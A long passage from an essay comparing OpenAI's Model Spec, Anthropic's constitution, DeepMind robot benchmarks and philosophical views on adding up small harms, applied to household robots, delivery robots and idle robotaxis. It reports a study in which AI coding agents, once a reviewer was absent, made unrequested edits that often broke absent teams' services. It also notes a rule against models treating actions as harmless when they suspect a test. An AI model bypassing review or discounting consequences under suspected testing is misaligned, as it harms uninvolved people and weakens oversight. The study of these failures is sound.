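In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users, to keep each action in proportion to the goal, and to prefer steps that are easy to undo. This is unusually close to a rule about bystanders, but OpenAI's examples of side effects are actions such as buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files. The passage doesn't mention robots, noise or blocked paths, or specify how to weigh the user's time against anyone else's. If the right trade-off between side effects,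 cost, speed and quality is unclear, the model should ask when practical and otherwise make reasonable assumptions.

For the vacuum cleaner, this wording favours waiting or starting at the far end of the flat, as long as the guests are an hour away. If they are due in 20 minutes, the answer depends on what counts as proportionate, and two careful readers could disagree. The preference for reversible steps doesn't help much either, because the neighbour can't get back a call that they had to cut short. In one of OpenAI's examples, by contrast, the model offers to archive old emails instead of deleting them, so that the user can recover them.

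The 2025 text also requires the user and the model to share an understanding of which side effects are acceptable. The neighbour has no part in that agreement, so in practice the user decides how much disruption to the neighbour matters, as in the example of the robot and the dirty rug. The robot couldn't easily settle the matter with the neighbour directly either. In OpenAI's example of a user having difficulty with a colleague or friend, the model may suggest how to approach that person but must never message them on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, a robot shouldn't ring the neighbour's bell to ask how long the call will last unless the user has agreed.

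OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: its models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

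A default in favour of social norms could matter more to bystanders than the rule on side effects, because much of what people expect from neighbours is good manners. Most people would probably put off vacuuming for a few minutes if they knew someone next door was on the phone. But they would expect some noise from other flats at two in the afternoon, so the norm doesn't clearly protect a neighbour whose call lasts an hour.

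While adding this default, OpenAI made the rule on side effects easier to override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the rule had moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he also relays an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference because users could already do much the same. The 2025 rule on acceptable side effects supports that assessment.

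Whether users should have this power depends on who bears the side effect. If a model is about to spend the user's money or delete the user's files, the user should decide. But when a robot vacuums for a user, the noise disturbs the neighbours. Under the current ranking, the robot would probably obey a user who said "vacuum now, whatever the neighbours think". Root rules are partly meant to prevent violations of the law, so the robot should presumably still refuse to vacuum at 3 a.m. in a city that forbids it.

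Two of the new context rules restrict what the robot may do with an answer like that. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Permission to drown out one call therefore shouldn't cover later calls. Under the Spec, models should also consider where information belongs. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts for her colleagues. Similarly, a robot that overhears a call could tell its owner that the noise might disturb someone, without repeating anything the neighbour said. Even so, the neighbour might mind the robot listening through the wall more than they mind its noise.

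One rule that stayed at the root level requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when the situation looks like a test. If a model ignored the voice behind the wall because it suspected a simulation, its developers would learn little about how it behaves in an occupied building.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. Choosing between making ten minutes of noise and leaving a floor half-cleaned is difficult because neither outcome is bad enough to decide the choice.

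OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that compliance with an earlier version was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover all kinds of behaviour, including tone and personality, so a model could score well and still be careless about people outside the conversation.

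### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to. Anthropic also asks Claude to act as a highly ethical professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for.

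In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic lists factors to weigh when a request could do harm, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented. Anthropic also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, so Claude can't simply refuse whenever somebody might object. This approach is closer to a weighted sum than anything in OpenAI's rule on side effects, but Anthropic doesn't assign weights to the factors. It also has no separate guidance for robots and doesn't say when an inconvenience is large enough to count as a harm.

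In the vacuuming case, the harm is likely but slight. It affects one or two people who haven't consented to it and lasts 20 minutes at most. Claude should therefore probably wait as long as waiting causes no problems. If the guests are about to arrive, it could tell the user about the neighbour's call, offer to leave the room beside the neighbour until last, and then start vacuuming.

The two documents are more likely to lead to different behaviour if the user insists. Under OpenAI's ranking, the model follows an explicit instruction unless a higher rule forbids the action. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment, although Claude seems unlikely to refuse to vacuum in the afternoon over such a minor disruption. Judgment could protect a neighbour in circumstances that no rule covers, such as when the neighbour is calling an ambulance. But it is also harder to predict, which is what the Amazon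 warehouse workers disliked about robots that adapt to each person.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's researchers have written rules specifically for robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

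The Three Laws handle minor disruption badly because they allow no trade-offs between laws. If disturbing a neighbour's phone call counts as harm, the robot may not vacuum during the call, however urgent the job is. If it doesn't count as harm, the robot must vacuum when ordered to, even when waiting would not inconvenience the user.

To find out which constitution best guides a robot across many situations, the researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV and used it to compare many constitutions, some written by people and some generated by AI. They also used software to amend the constitutions, which in one case raised a generated constitution's agreement with the benchmark from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

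*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's first report on these robot models, defines the benchmark's score as how often a model's yes-or-no judgments of safety match people's. Some of the scenarios come from records of real injuries. A robot that vacuums while people nearby are on the phone could therefore get a perfect score on the scenarios, because nobody would class the noise as unsafe. The score also doesn't measure how much worse one safe action is than another.

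The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, came with *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. It has models judge how severe a risk is, which is a better fit for weighing one outcome against another, but the risks are still physical. It also adds videos and tasks that involve physical constraints. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers of protection. One keeps the robot from producing hate speech or revealing personal information when it talks to people, another has it think about safety before it acts, and a low-level system prevents collisions. These layers don't cover the neighbour's call, since running a vacuum cleaner on the other side of a wall involves neither harmful speech nor a collision.

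### Whether models recognize bad manners

In 2022 Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes published MANNERS-DB, a collection of simulated living-room scenes for which people rated how appropriate various robot actions, including vacuuming, would be. Ratings on a scale suit minor disruption better than a division into safe and unsafe. A planner could turn a low rating into a penalty, but someone would still have to decide how many minutes of cleaning one point on the scale is worth.

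EgoNormia, which Rezaei, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests general-purpose models on 1,853 videos filmed from a person's point of view. The model must choose the most fitting action and the best reason for it. The test covers norms such as politeness, personal distance, cooperation, privacy and safety. In the first release, the best model scored 45 per cent and people scored 92 per cent.

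Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the 45 per cent is a poor guide to what current ones can do. The human score is more informative because it shows that people largely agree on what is appropriate in these scenes. They may agree less on questions of degree, such as how long to keep guests waiting for a clean floor. A model that recognizes a norm may also fail to follow it when it has a job to finish.

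### Favours at an absent team's expense

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies agents that have jobs to finish. The agents are software rather than robots, but the experiment includes people who resemble bystanders, namely teams that depend on shared files and aren't there to object. Zilberstein also worked on the slack method for side effects.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Each may edit only their own files. If Alice needs a change in one of Bob's files, the rules require her to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't harm the absent teams. The reviewer then becomes unavailable. Bob can still edit his own file for Alice, which the researchers call a favour, but nobody tells him to and he earns nothing for it.

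In some tasks, which the researchers call traps, the obvious change would break an absent team's service. Each trap also had another change that would have met Alice's need without breaking anything. The agents received only their own test results, so by default they didn't learn about the damage.

Choudhury and colleagues ran 100 sequences of tasks with each of four models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5.5. At least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of the sequences. On trap tasks, 43.7 per cent of completed favours harmed an absent team. Bob hardly ever refused outright. When he didn't make the change, he usually did nothing or endorsed the idea without acting on it.

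Claude's favours did harm in at most 1.4 per cent of trap cases, because it often found the safe alternative, while the rates for the other three models ranged from 25.0 to 75.2 per cent. Early experience also affected the harm rate. Each sequence began with two tasks while the reviewer was still available. GPT's later harm rate was 25.0 per cent when those two tasks were traps, compared with 49.7 per cent when they were safe. DeepSeek and Gemini showed the same pattern.

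### Reducing the harm without losing the help

The researchers tried several remedies, all on the GPT model. Telling the agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped Alice from asking Bob directly, but Bob could still see her requests in a shared channel and often acted on them. Favours fell from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks, and the share that did harm barely changed. Telling each agent to edit only what its own task required ended the favours, but with the reviewer away, Alice then had almost no way to finish.

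Two other remedies made favours safer without forbidding them. One was a penalty for harming the absent team, similar to the trained penalties for side effects in simulated worlds. The other was feedback after each task. When something had broken, "raw" feedback listed the recently edited files, while "causal" feedback identified the exact change that broke it. With causal feedback, the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, and the agents completed more favours than before.

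Each condition had 200 trap tasks, so the published percentages can be turned into counts.

| Condition | Favours completed | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty left only two fewer harmful favours than causal feedback, a difference that could easily be chance. Causal feedback has the advantage because it produced 31 more harmless ones. If we take the counts at face value, the penalty would be better only if one harmful favour outweighs more than 15 harmless ones.

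Time pressure also made Bob less helpful. He normally had 15 turns to complete a task. With eight, he did favours on 43 per cent of tasks, and with four he did none, although he still finished his own work. When the researchers told him to help if he could, the rate rose to 87 per cent with the same four turns. He could have helped without the instruction, but he put his own task first when turns were scarce. A robot on a tight schedule might also stop considering bystanders, though the experiment measured help for a colleague, not consideration for strangers.

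### From absent teams to neighbours

The household robot is in a position much like Bob's. The user can talk to it, but the neighbour doesn't know about the request. If a model tends to help the people who talk to it at the expense of others, a robot could do the same. The results for Claude suggest that a model can avoid much of this harm without being told about it afterwards, at least when a safe alternative exists.

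However, the most effective rule in the experiment, which keeps agents to their own tasks, would not help the neighbour. Choudhury and colleagues assume that agents cause no harm as long as they stick to those tasks, but the vacuum cleaner is doing exactly the job it was given. Most of the disruption in corridors, stations and sidewalks also comes from robots doing their assigned work rather than favours for someone else.

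Feedback is also much harder to arrange. In the software experiment, the researchers could undo Bob's change and rerun the absent team's tests to see whether the change had caused the failure. A neighbour's telephone call can't be rerun with the vacuum cleaner off. The robot would need the neighbour to report the problem, perhaps through an app, and would then have to work out which of that afternoon's noises it had made. This might work for a neighbour who has a call at two every weekday, but it would help little with travellers in a station, who are gone before the robot could use what it had learned.

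The harms also differ in degree. A broken service is a clear failure, and the experiment always had a harmless alternative. A robot often has to choose between a slightly muffled call and a slightly dirtier floor, and it couldn't learn which to accept from feedback that only identified a disturbance.

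## When small disruptions add up and who bears them

A robot vacuum that drowns out one phone call does little harm, but a company with many robots causes small disruptions like this thousands of times a day. For example, if a thousand delivery robots each make 20 trips a day, meet five people per trip and delay each person by only three seconds, pedestrians lose a total of 300,000 seconds a day, or about 83 hours.

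How much time each person loses depends on how the encounters are spread. If 500,000 people share the 100,000 daily encounters evenly, each meets a robot every five days and loses less than four minutes a year. If the encounters all fall on 5,000 people who live or work near busy restaurants, each loses a minute a day, or about six hours a year.

The figure of 83 hours sounds alarming partly because it leaves out the benefits, which also add up. If each of the 20,000 deliveries saves a customer five minutes, customers save about 1,667 hours a day. But philosophers disagree about whether small losses to different people should be added up at all.

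### Medicine, sandwiches and three-second delays

Suppose a robot can take a crowded street, where it delays everyone it meets by three seconds, or a quiet street, which takes a minute longer and delays nobody. It might be carrying a sandwich, or medicine for someone who will be in severe pain until it arrives.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding up small harms, even against a very large one. He argues that some number of mild headaches is worse than one sprained ankle, some number of sprained ankles is worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to a death. If every step is right and "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion has to find a step where no number of the lesser harm outweighs one instance of the greater. Choosing the last step would mean claiming that one death is worse than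 the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives, but most people don't think the US has a duty to impose one, even though the benefit of driving faster is mainly convenience.

The quiet street delays the sandwich customer by 60 seconds, and the crowded street delays 30 pedestrians by a total of 90 seconds. If we add up losses in this way and all these seconds are equally bad, the robot should take the quiet street. For the medicine, suppose a second of severe pain is as bad as 100 seconds of delay. The patient's 60 extra seconds of pain are then as bad as 6,000 seconds of delay, so the robot should take the crowded street unless it would delay more than 2,000 people by three seconds each. Few robots will meet that many people on one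 trip, so adding up delays is unlikely to hold up urgent medicine.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon opposed this kind of sum in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Parfit's *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* describes Scanlon's best-known example. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and the station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. Scanlon thinks the station should help Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. In its simplest form, this approach compares the strongest individual objection on each side. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break ties, and suggests that it may also count when the burdens are close in size.

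The patient waiting for medicine is in much the same position as Jones, so the robot should take the crowded street. But by the same comparison, it should also take the crowded street when delivering a sandwich, since the detour would delay the customer by a minute and the crowded route would delay no pedestrian by more than three seconds. An approach meant to protect one person from a crowd can therefore favour a delivery company over pedestrians, because its robots delay many people by only a little each.

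Scanlon may have an answer, because he judges the principles that permit actions rather than each action separately. Someone who lives beside a busy restaurant could object to a principle that lets robots delay people whenever this speeds up lunch, since they might lose six hours a year. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says his original formulation has serious problems but still defends the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to others. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that reasoning from individuals' objections, properly applied, supports taking the number of people affected into account in some trade-offs but not others.

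A compromise by Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, counts a person's claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, explains how to decide which claims are strong enough:

1. Work out the strength of each person's claim from how much they stand to gain and how badly off they would otherwise be.
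2. Imagine being each person, with as much concern for yourself as morality permits. Ask whether you could put your own claim ahead of the strongest competing one.
3. Ignore the claims for which the answer is no.
4. Choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the remaining claims, weighted by strength.

A pedestrian could not decently insist on saving three seconds if that left a stranger in severe pain for another minute. Under this test, pedestrians' delays don't count against delivering the medicine faster, however many people the robot meets. But a pedestrian could reasonably care more about three seconds of their own time than about a stranger getting a sandwich a minute sooner, so the delays count against delivering the sandwich faster. A robot carrying the sandwich should take the quiet street if it would otherwise delay more than 20 people, because their delays would total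 more than the minute saved.

Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, most of them philosophy students in London or members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life, but that preventing headaches never could. Only about 4 per cent said that preventing enough cases of either could take priority. Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond.

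His examples also concern which naturally occurring harms a public health system should relieve, whereas the robot causes the delays itself. A pedestrian may have a stronger complaint about three seconds that a company takes from them than about three seconds that it fails to save them. The test could also encourage a company to put one urgent parcel in every robot, since pedestrians' delays would then no longer count against delivering the sandwiches on board.

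Parfit thinks Scanlon misidentified what is wrong with sacrificing Jones. He thinks the mistake is to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed, and he sees nothing wrong with counting how many people are affected. In one of his examples, Jack and a million other people will die at 30. Doctors can give Jack 40 more years, or give everyone, including Jack, five more. Comparing Jack's gain with each other person's gain separately favours giving Jack the 40 years, which Parfit considers clearly wrong. He proposes giving more weight to people who are worse off and then adding up the results.

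The four approaches give different answers when the robot would delay 30 or 3,000 people:

| Approach | Medicine, 30 people | Medicine, 3,000 people | Sandwich, 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all losses | Crowded street | Quiet street | Quiet street |
| Compare one person with one person | Crowded street | Crowded street | Crowded street |
| Add up only claims that are strong enough | Crowded street | Crowded street | Quiet street |
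| Add up losses, with extra weight for the worse-off | Crowded street | Depends on the extra weight | Quiet street |

With 3,000 people, the pedestrians lose 9,000 seconds in total, 1.5 times the patient's 6,000, so the crowded street is better only if each second the patient loses counts more than 1.5 times as much because the patient is worse off. With 30 people, all four approaches agree about the medicine. Designers can therefore decide how robots should handle most urgent deliveries without resolving the philosophical dispute, though the dispute matters much more for the sandwich.

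### One trip or the whole fleet

A company might accept that 83 hours is a serious loss but say that no single trip is to blame, since each one takes only 15 seconds of pedestrians' time. Parfit's rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) discusses a much worse version of this excuse, in which each of many torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of many victims, so no torturer makes any one victim's pain noticeably worse. In an earlier book, Parfit had suggested that each torturer acts wrongly by belonging to a group that together inflicts great suffering. In the draft, he prefers to add up the effects of each torturer's own act across all the victims.

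Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible harms to many people but finds Parfit's arguments for this highly questionable. One depends on the idea that pain can get worse without the person noticing. Lost time doesn't raise that problem, because a clock can measure a delay that nobody notices. Parfit says his argument is less controversial when the losses are merely trivial, and gives the example of commuters who each waste a little of everyone else's time.

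Under the approach Parfit prefers, a single robot trip is responsible for 15 seconds of delay, not 83 hours. The 15-second figure holds as long as each robot causes the same delay however many others are out. It fails when there is a threshold, as on the Chicago sidewalk where three robots would leave a gap and a fourth would close it.

An engineer who changes the fleet's software, however, affects all 100,000 daily encounters with one decision. Shortening each by a second would save pedestrians about 28 hours a day. If the change took 500 hours of engineering work, it would save pedestrians that much time in 18 days. A company that considered only single trips might never find that work worth doing.

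Ignoring small losses can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents orders one delivery a day, and each delivery saves the customer a minute but delays 100 other residents by a second each. If the delays fall evenly, every resident gains 60 seconds a day from their own order and loses 100 seconds to other people's, although the customer's minute outweighs any one resident's second.

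### Whether people get used to robots

The calculations so far treat the hundredth encounter like the first, but people may react less as they get used to robots, which psychologists call habituation, or they may become less tolerant. If each encounter annoys someone 10 per cent less than the one before, the total annoyance over a lifetime can never exceed ten times that of the first encounter. If each annoys them 1 per cent more, the annoyance per encounter doubles after about 70. Neither change affects the time lost, which remains three seconds per encounter.

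The evidence from real places is thin and mixed. People stopped following the CoBots out of curiosity once the novelty wore off, while Ainsley Harris in Chicago stopped liking delivery robots as their numbers grew. The Santa Monica residents who heard beeping when there was none seem to have become more sensitive to it. These observations of particular people and places don't compare the same large group at the start and after several months, so designers can't use them to work out how much to adjust the weight for familiarity.

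When a robot's novelty fades and people stop staring or complaining, they may no longer mind it, or they may have given up objecting or started walking down another street. To find out which, a city could interview the same residents in the first month and a year later, including those who had changed their route. It could then remove the robots for two weeks and ask whether anyone wanted them back. People who no longer minded the robots would notice little difference, while those who had given up objecting would be relieved.

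### Where idle robotaxis go

Complaints can also fall because the disruption has moved to someone else's street. In May 2026, Waymo's cars began parking between rides outside Chuck Hudson's home in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. In *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), Hudson said they came six to twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning. Their headlights shone through his windows, and he could hear their reversing alerts in his bedroom. Another resident objected to losing already scarce parking spaces, while a third said the cars didn't bother her because they usually left quickly.

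Hudson complained to Waymo and his council member, Traci Park. The company eventually stopped using his block, but he said nearby streets were still affected. Park said Waymo had since agreed that its cars would stop waiting in Westchester altogether. But the cars have to go somewhere between rides, and if they move to a street where nobody complains, Waymo will receive fewer complaints even if they disturb just as many people.

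Waymo said that parking between trips reduces congestion and saves energy. A simulation by researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley supports the claim that parking reduces driving. In *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, Hubbard (2026) interviewed Michael Hyland, one of the researchers. The simulation had 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. When the cars could not wait at the curb, the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day, partly because the software sent idle cars on short trips around areas where it expected demand.

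The size of the effect is less clear, because two accounts of it conflict. Hubbard writes that allowing cars to wait at the curb cut driving by nearly 60 per cent, while Hyland says that banning it increased driving by 60 per cent. The ban adds nearly 340,000 kilometres a day, or about 5 kilometres per trip, if Hubbard's figure is right, and about 212,000 kilometres a day, or 3.1 per trip, if Hyland's is. Both are large, but a city weighing the extra traffic against residents' sleep would need to know which is correct.

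Waymo proposed the research and helped design the experiments, though Hyland says the researchers made the final choices and used other companies' data. He also says it was fairly obvious in advance that a ban on waiting would increase driving. The simulation didn't model congestion, so it can't show how much the extra driving would delay anyone. Restricting waiting only in carefully chosen places increased driving much less than a general ban did.

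Idle cars can also park off the street. *Off-Street Parking for TNC Vehicles to Reduce Cruising Traffic* (2020), which uses a model of ride-hailing based on San Francisco, found that a larger share of idle cars park when more spaces are available. But off-street lots can also disturb their neighbours, and a judge in Santa Monica found that Waymo's lots there were probably a public nuisance.

A company could also keep fewer cars idle, but its passengers would wait longer. In the 2020 model, the average wait is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle cars. Halving the wait from four minutes to two therefore takes four times as many idle cars, all of which need somewhere to go. Residents might reasonably ask whether saving a passenger two minutes is worth the extra cars outside their homes.

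A circling car passes many homes for a few seconds each, while a parked one may disturb a single household for much longer. Rotating the parking places can reduce the burden on the worst-affected household without more driving. If twelve cars a day stop outside one home, spreading them over 84 equally close blocks would bring each block one car a week. The total disturbance might not fall, since the number of stops is the same, but Hudson would have far less to complain about. The company would have to make sure it wasn't just leaving out the streets where residents complained most.

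### People who gain nothing and never agreed

Many of the people robots disturb get nothing from them and never agreed to have them there. A company might reply that an elected council approved its robots, that residents can use the service, or that people accept some inconvenience by going out. Norcross examines similar defences of high speed limits and finds exceptions to all of them. Only about 39 per cent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, speed limits weren't a campaign issue, and children can't vote. Some victims never benefit from faster driving, and many people can't get groceries or medical care without using the roads.

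The same exceptions apply to sidewalks. A child or a visitor can't vote for an alderman, and someone who walks to work can't easily avoid the sidewalk. But Norcross's point is that most people accept higher speed limits even though these excuses fail, not that driving fast is wrong. If they are right, a lack of consent can't be enough to rule out every useful activity that burdens others.

Scanlon doesn't require actual agreement either. He judges a principle by whether people have good reasons to reject it, and he regrets calling his theory "contractualism" because the name suggests a contract. He contrasts his view with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view that every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a rule to having no rule. Under Gaus's test, one pedestrian who cared nothing for other people could block a rule requiring everyone to make way for medicine.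 Scanlon would weigh that pedestrian's objection against the patient's need, so the pedestrian would have a better case against making way for a less important delivery, such as sandwiches.

Another common defence, that everyone benefits eventually, can fail because some people who lose time to robots never use them. Suppose a resident loses a minute a week to robots and orders one delivery a month, which saves ten minutes. Over a year, the resident loses 52 minutes and saves 120, while a neighbour who never orders just loses the 52. The two gain eight minutes each on average, which hides the neighbour's loss. Lower prices, fewer cars or improvements paid for by city fees might make up for that loss, but the company would have to show that these benefits reach people who don't order. A wheelchair user who loses far more than a minute a week would need a much larger benefit.

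Companies can also point out that people disturb one another. Walkers stop to read their phones, neighbours vacuum, and couriers block doorways. If a courier on foot would have delayed the same five people by two seconds each, each robot trip adds only five seconds of delay instead of 15, and the thousand robots add about 28 hours a day instead of 83. It is therefore reasonable to compare robots with the couriers they replace, but the comparison doesn't excuse the 28 hours they add.

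People also put up with each other partly because they may need the same patience themselves later, but a pedestrian who makes room for a robot may never need anything from its owner. A company can also block many more places at once than a person can, because it can put another thousand robots on the sidewalk if it has the money.
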